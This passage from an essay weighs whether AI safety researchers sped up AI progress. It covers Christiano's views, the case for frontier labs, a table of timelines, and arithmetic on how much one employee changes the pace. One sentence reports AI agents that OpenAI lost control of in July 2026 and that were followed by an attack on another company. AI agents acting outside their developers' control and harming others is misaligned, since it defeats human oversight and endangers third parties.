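When another participant credited safety researchers with some of the field's most valuable ideas, Christiano replied that most of their ideas had been irrelevant to progress. He thought machine learning had long overvalued clever ideas and undervalued spending money on bigger models. In his view, safety-minded people had accelerated AI almost entirely by helping to correct that mistake sooner, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. They did this deliberately, he said, expecting a big advance in capabilities, and not as a by-product of safety research.

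The available estimates fit his claim. Cottier thought that knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by about six months, while Christiano put the effect of his own work at a few days. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Cottier was estimating the effect on two rivals' language models and Christiano the effect on when powerful AI arrives. But even if powerful AI arrived sooner by only a tenth of the six months, that would be 18 days. Some of the people involved were motivated by safety, but that did not reduce the effect.

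Anthropic gives two main reasons for training frontier models. The first is that some dangers, and some methods for dealing with them, can be studied properly only in very capable models. The second is that if others will build powerful AI anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the front, where they can influence rivals and lawmakers. OpenAI made a similar argument in early 2023, stating that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though a reader of that statement asked which work the company meant.

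Christiano was unconvinced by the argument from research. He thought safety researchers should do the work possible at the current scale, design experiments that detect problems sooner, and prepare to study stronger models once they exist. Much of the apparent value of scaling up early comes from being the first to make discoveries that someone could make just as easily later. Avoiding every project with a capabilities externality would go further than waiting to scale up, because some discoveries would never be made. He called the question complicated and his answer a best guess.

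Suppose models good enough for useful safety experiments would arrive in year 6 and dangerous ones in year 10, leaving four years for the experiments. A safety-minded developer scales up and gets the useful models in year 5.

| When dangerous models then arrive | Years for experiments | Years lost before the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Year 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Year 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Year 10 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, the developer gains nothing by starting early, because researchers have the same four years with useful models and everyone has a year less to prepare. Scaling up early helps only if progress afterwards is slower than it would have been. Christiano believed that this happens to some extent, which is one reason he didn't consider the matter settled. Even then, it helps only if researchers use the extra time for safety. A company that releases the model and raises money for a bigger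 one also brings the danger closer.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also objects that nobody has a theory that predicts which models are safe to build, so each advance is a riskier gamble than the last. Something safe on GPT-3 might be unsafe on GPT-4, and a developer can't be sure of getting to study the problem before it causes harm. The AI agents that OpenAI lost control of in July 2026 gave researchers a real failure to examine, but only after an attack on another company.

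Christiano thought OpenAI's acceleration was probably bad for humanity's chances of survival, though he didn't think the case was obvious. He thought Anthropic sped up the field much less and had a more credible claim to be safer than the alternatives, so he expected its work to do more good than harm. Still, he felt "significant unease about this kind of plan" and wouldn't have carried it out himself. Conjecture asked how he could feel that way and still expect the plan to be good. A newcomer to the field added that outsiders couldn't make out Anthropic's reasoning. They could see only its work on capabilities and ChatGPT-like systems, along with some experimental research on testing models and understanding how they work internally.

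Christiano's judgement was based partly on Anthropic's position in 2023, when it was a follower with one unreleased assistant. By June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 was the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's index, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic's effect on the field's pace is still small. The case for Anthropic now depends much more on whether it is safer than its rivals and can persuade them to be more careful.

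### Joining a frontier developer

In 2025, the same disagreement came up in a debate about whether Anthropic's leading researchers had sped up AI. A participant who defended working there agreed that they had significantly hastened powerful AI and that GPT-3 had no direct safety benefit. He was still glad that GPT-3 had come early. He thought that without OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, none of the leading companies would care about the risk. He also thought that developers would have scaled up language models later, on cheaper chips, and that progress would have been faster and harder to follow. His opponent pointed out that the boom in language models had increased investment in chips, so the availability of cheaper chips partly depended on the boom.

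For an ordinary employee, the defender thought the effect on timelines was tiny and the possible effect on safety much larger. The earlier formula supports the first part. In a field of 5,000 capabilities researchers, one more adds 0.02% to the workforce and so about 0.006% to the pace. Over five years, that brings powerful AI closer by

$$0.00006 \times 1{,}826 \text{ days} \approx 0.11 \text{ days}$$

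or less than three hours. A safety researcher with B at 10% would contribute about a quarter of an hour, and either figure shrinks if the company would have hired someone almost as good.

The formula is less reassuring when many people follow the same reasoning. If a thousand more people worked on capabilities, the pace would rise by about 6%, and five years of progress would take about three months less. The formula also assumes that everyone has an average effect. A founder, or someone who might lead a large training run or invent a widely used method, should expect a far larger effect than the formula gives.

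Whether the effect on safety is large enough to compensate depends on what safety researchers can achieve inside a company. The defender believed that practical work on current models could make AI safe, and that this work needed people at the frontier who cared about the risk. He thought even those who disagreed should allow that they might be wrong. His opponent thought it hopeless to try to catch up on safety while companies compete to release ever more general systems. He wanted the safety community to insist that developers define each model's purpose and test for it, as makers of other critical software do. Another critic thought practical alignment work speeds up AI development anyway, partly by making AI more acceptable to governments.

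By 2026 employees were also trying to influence the pace of development directly, most visibly with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They can see the training plans and failures that make a call for slower development credible. But they are also paid by the companies they want to slow down, and no public evidence shows how much the letter affected the pauses that followed. A researcher who takes a job mainly to gain this kind of influence should therefore decide beforehand what would count as influence, and when to leave if they don't have it.
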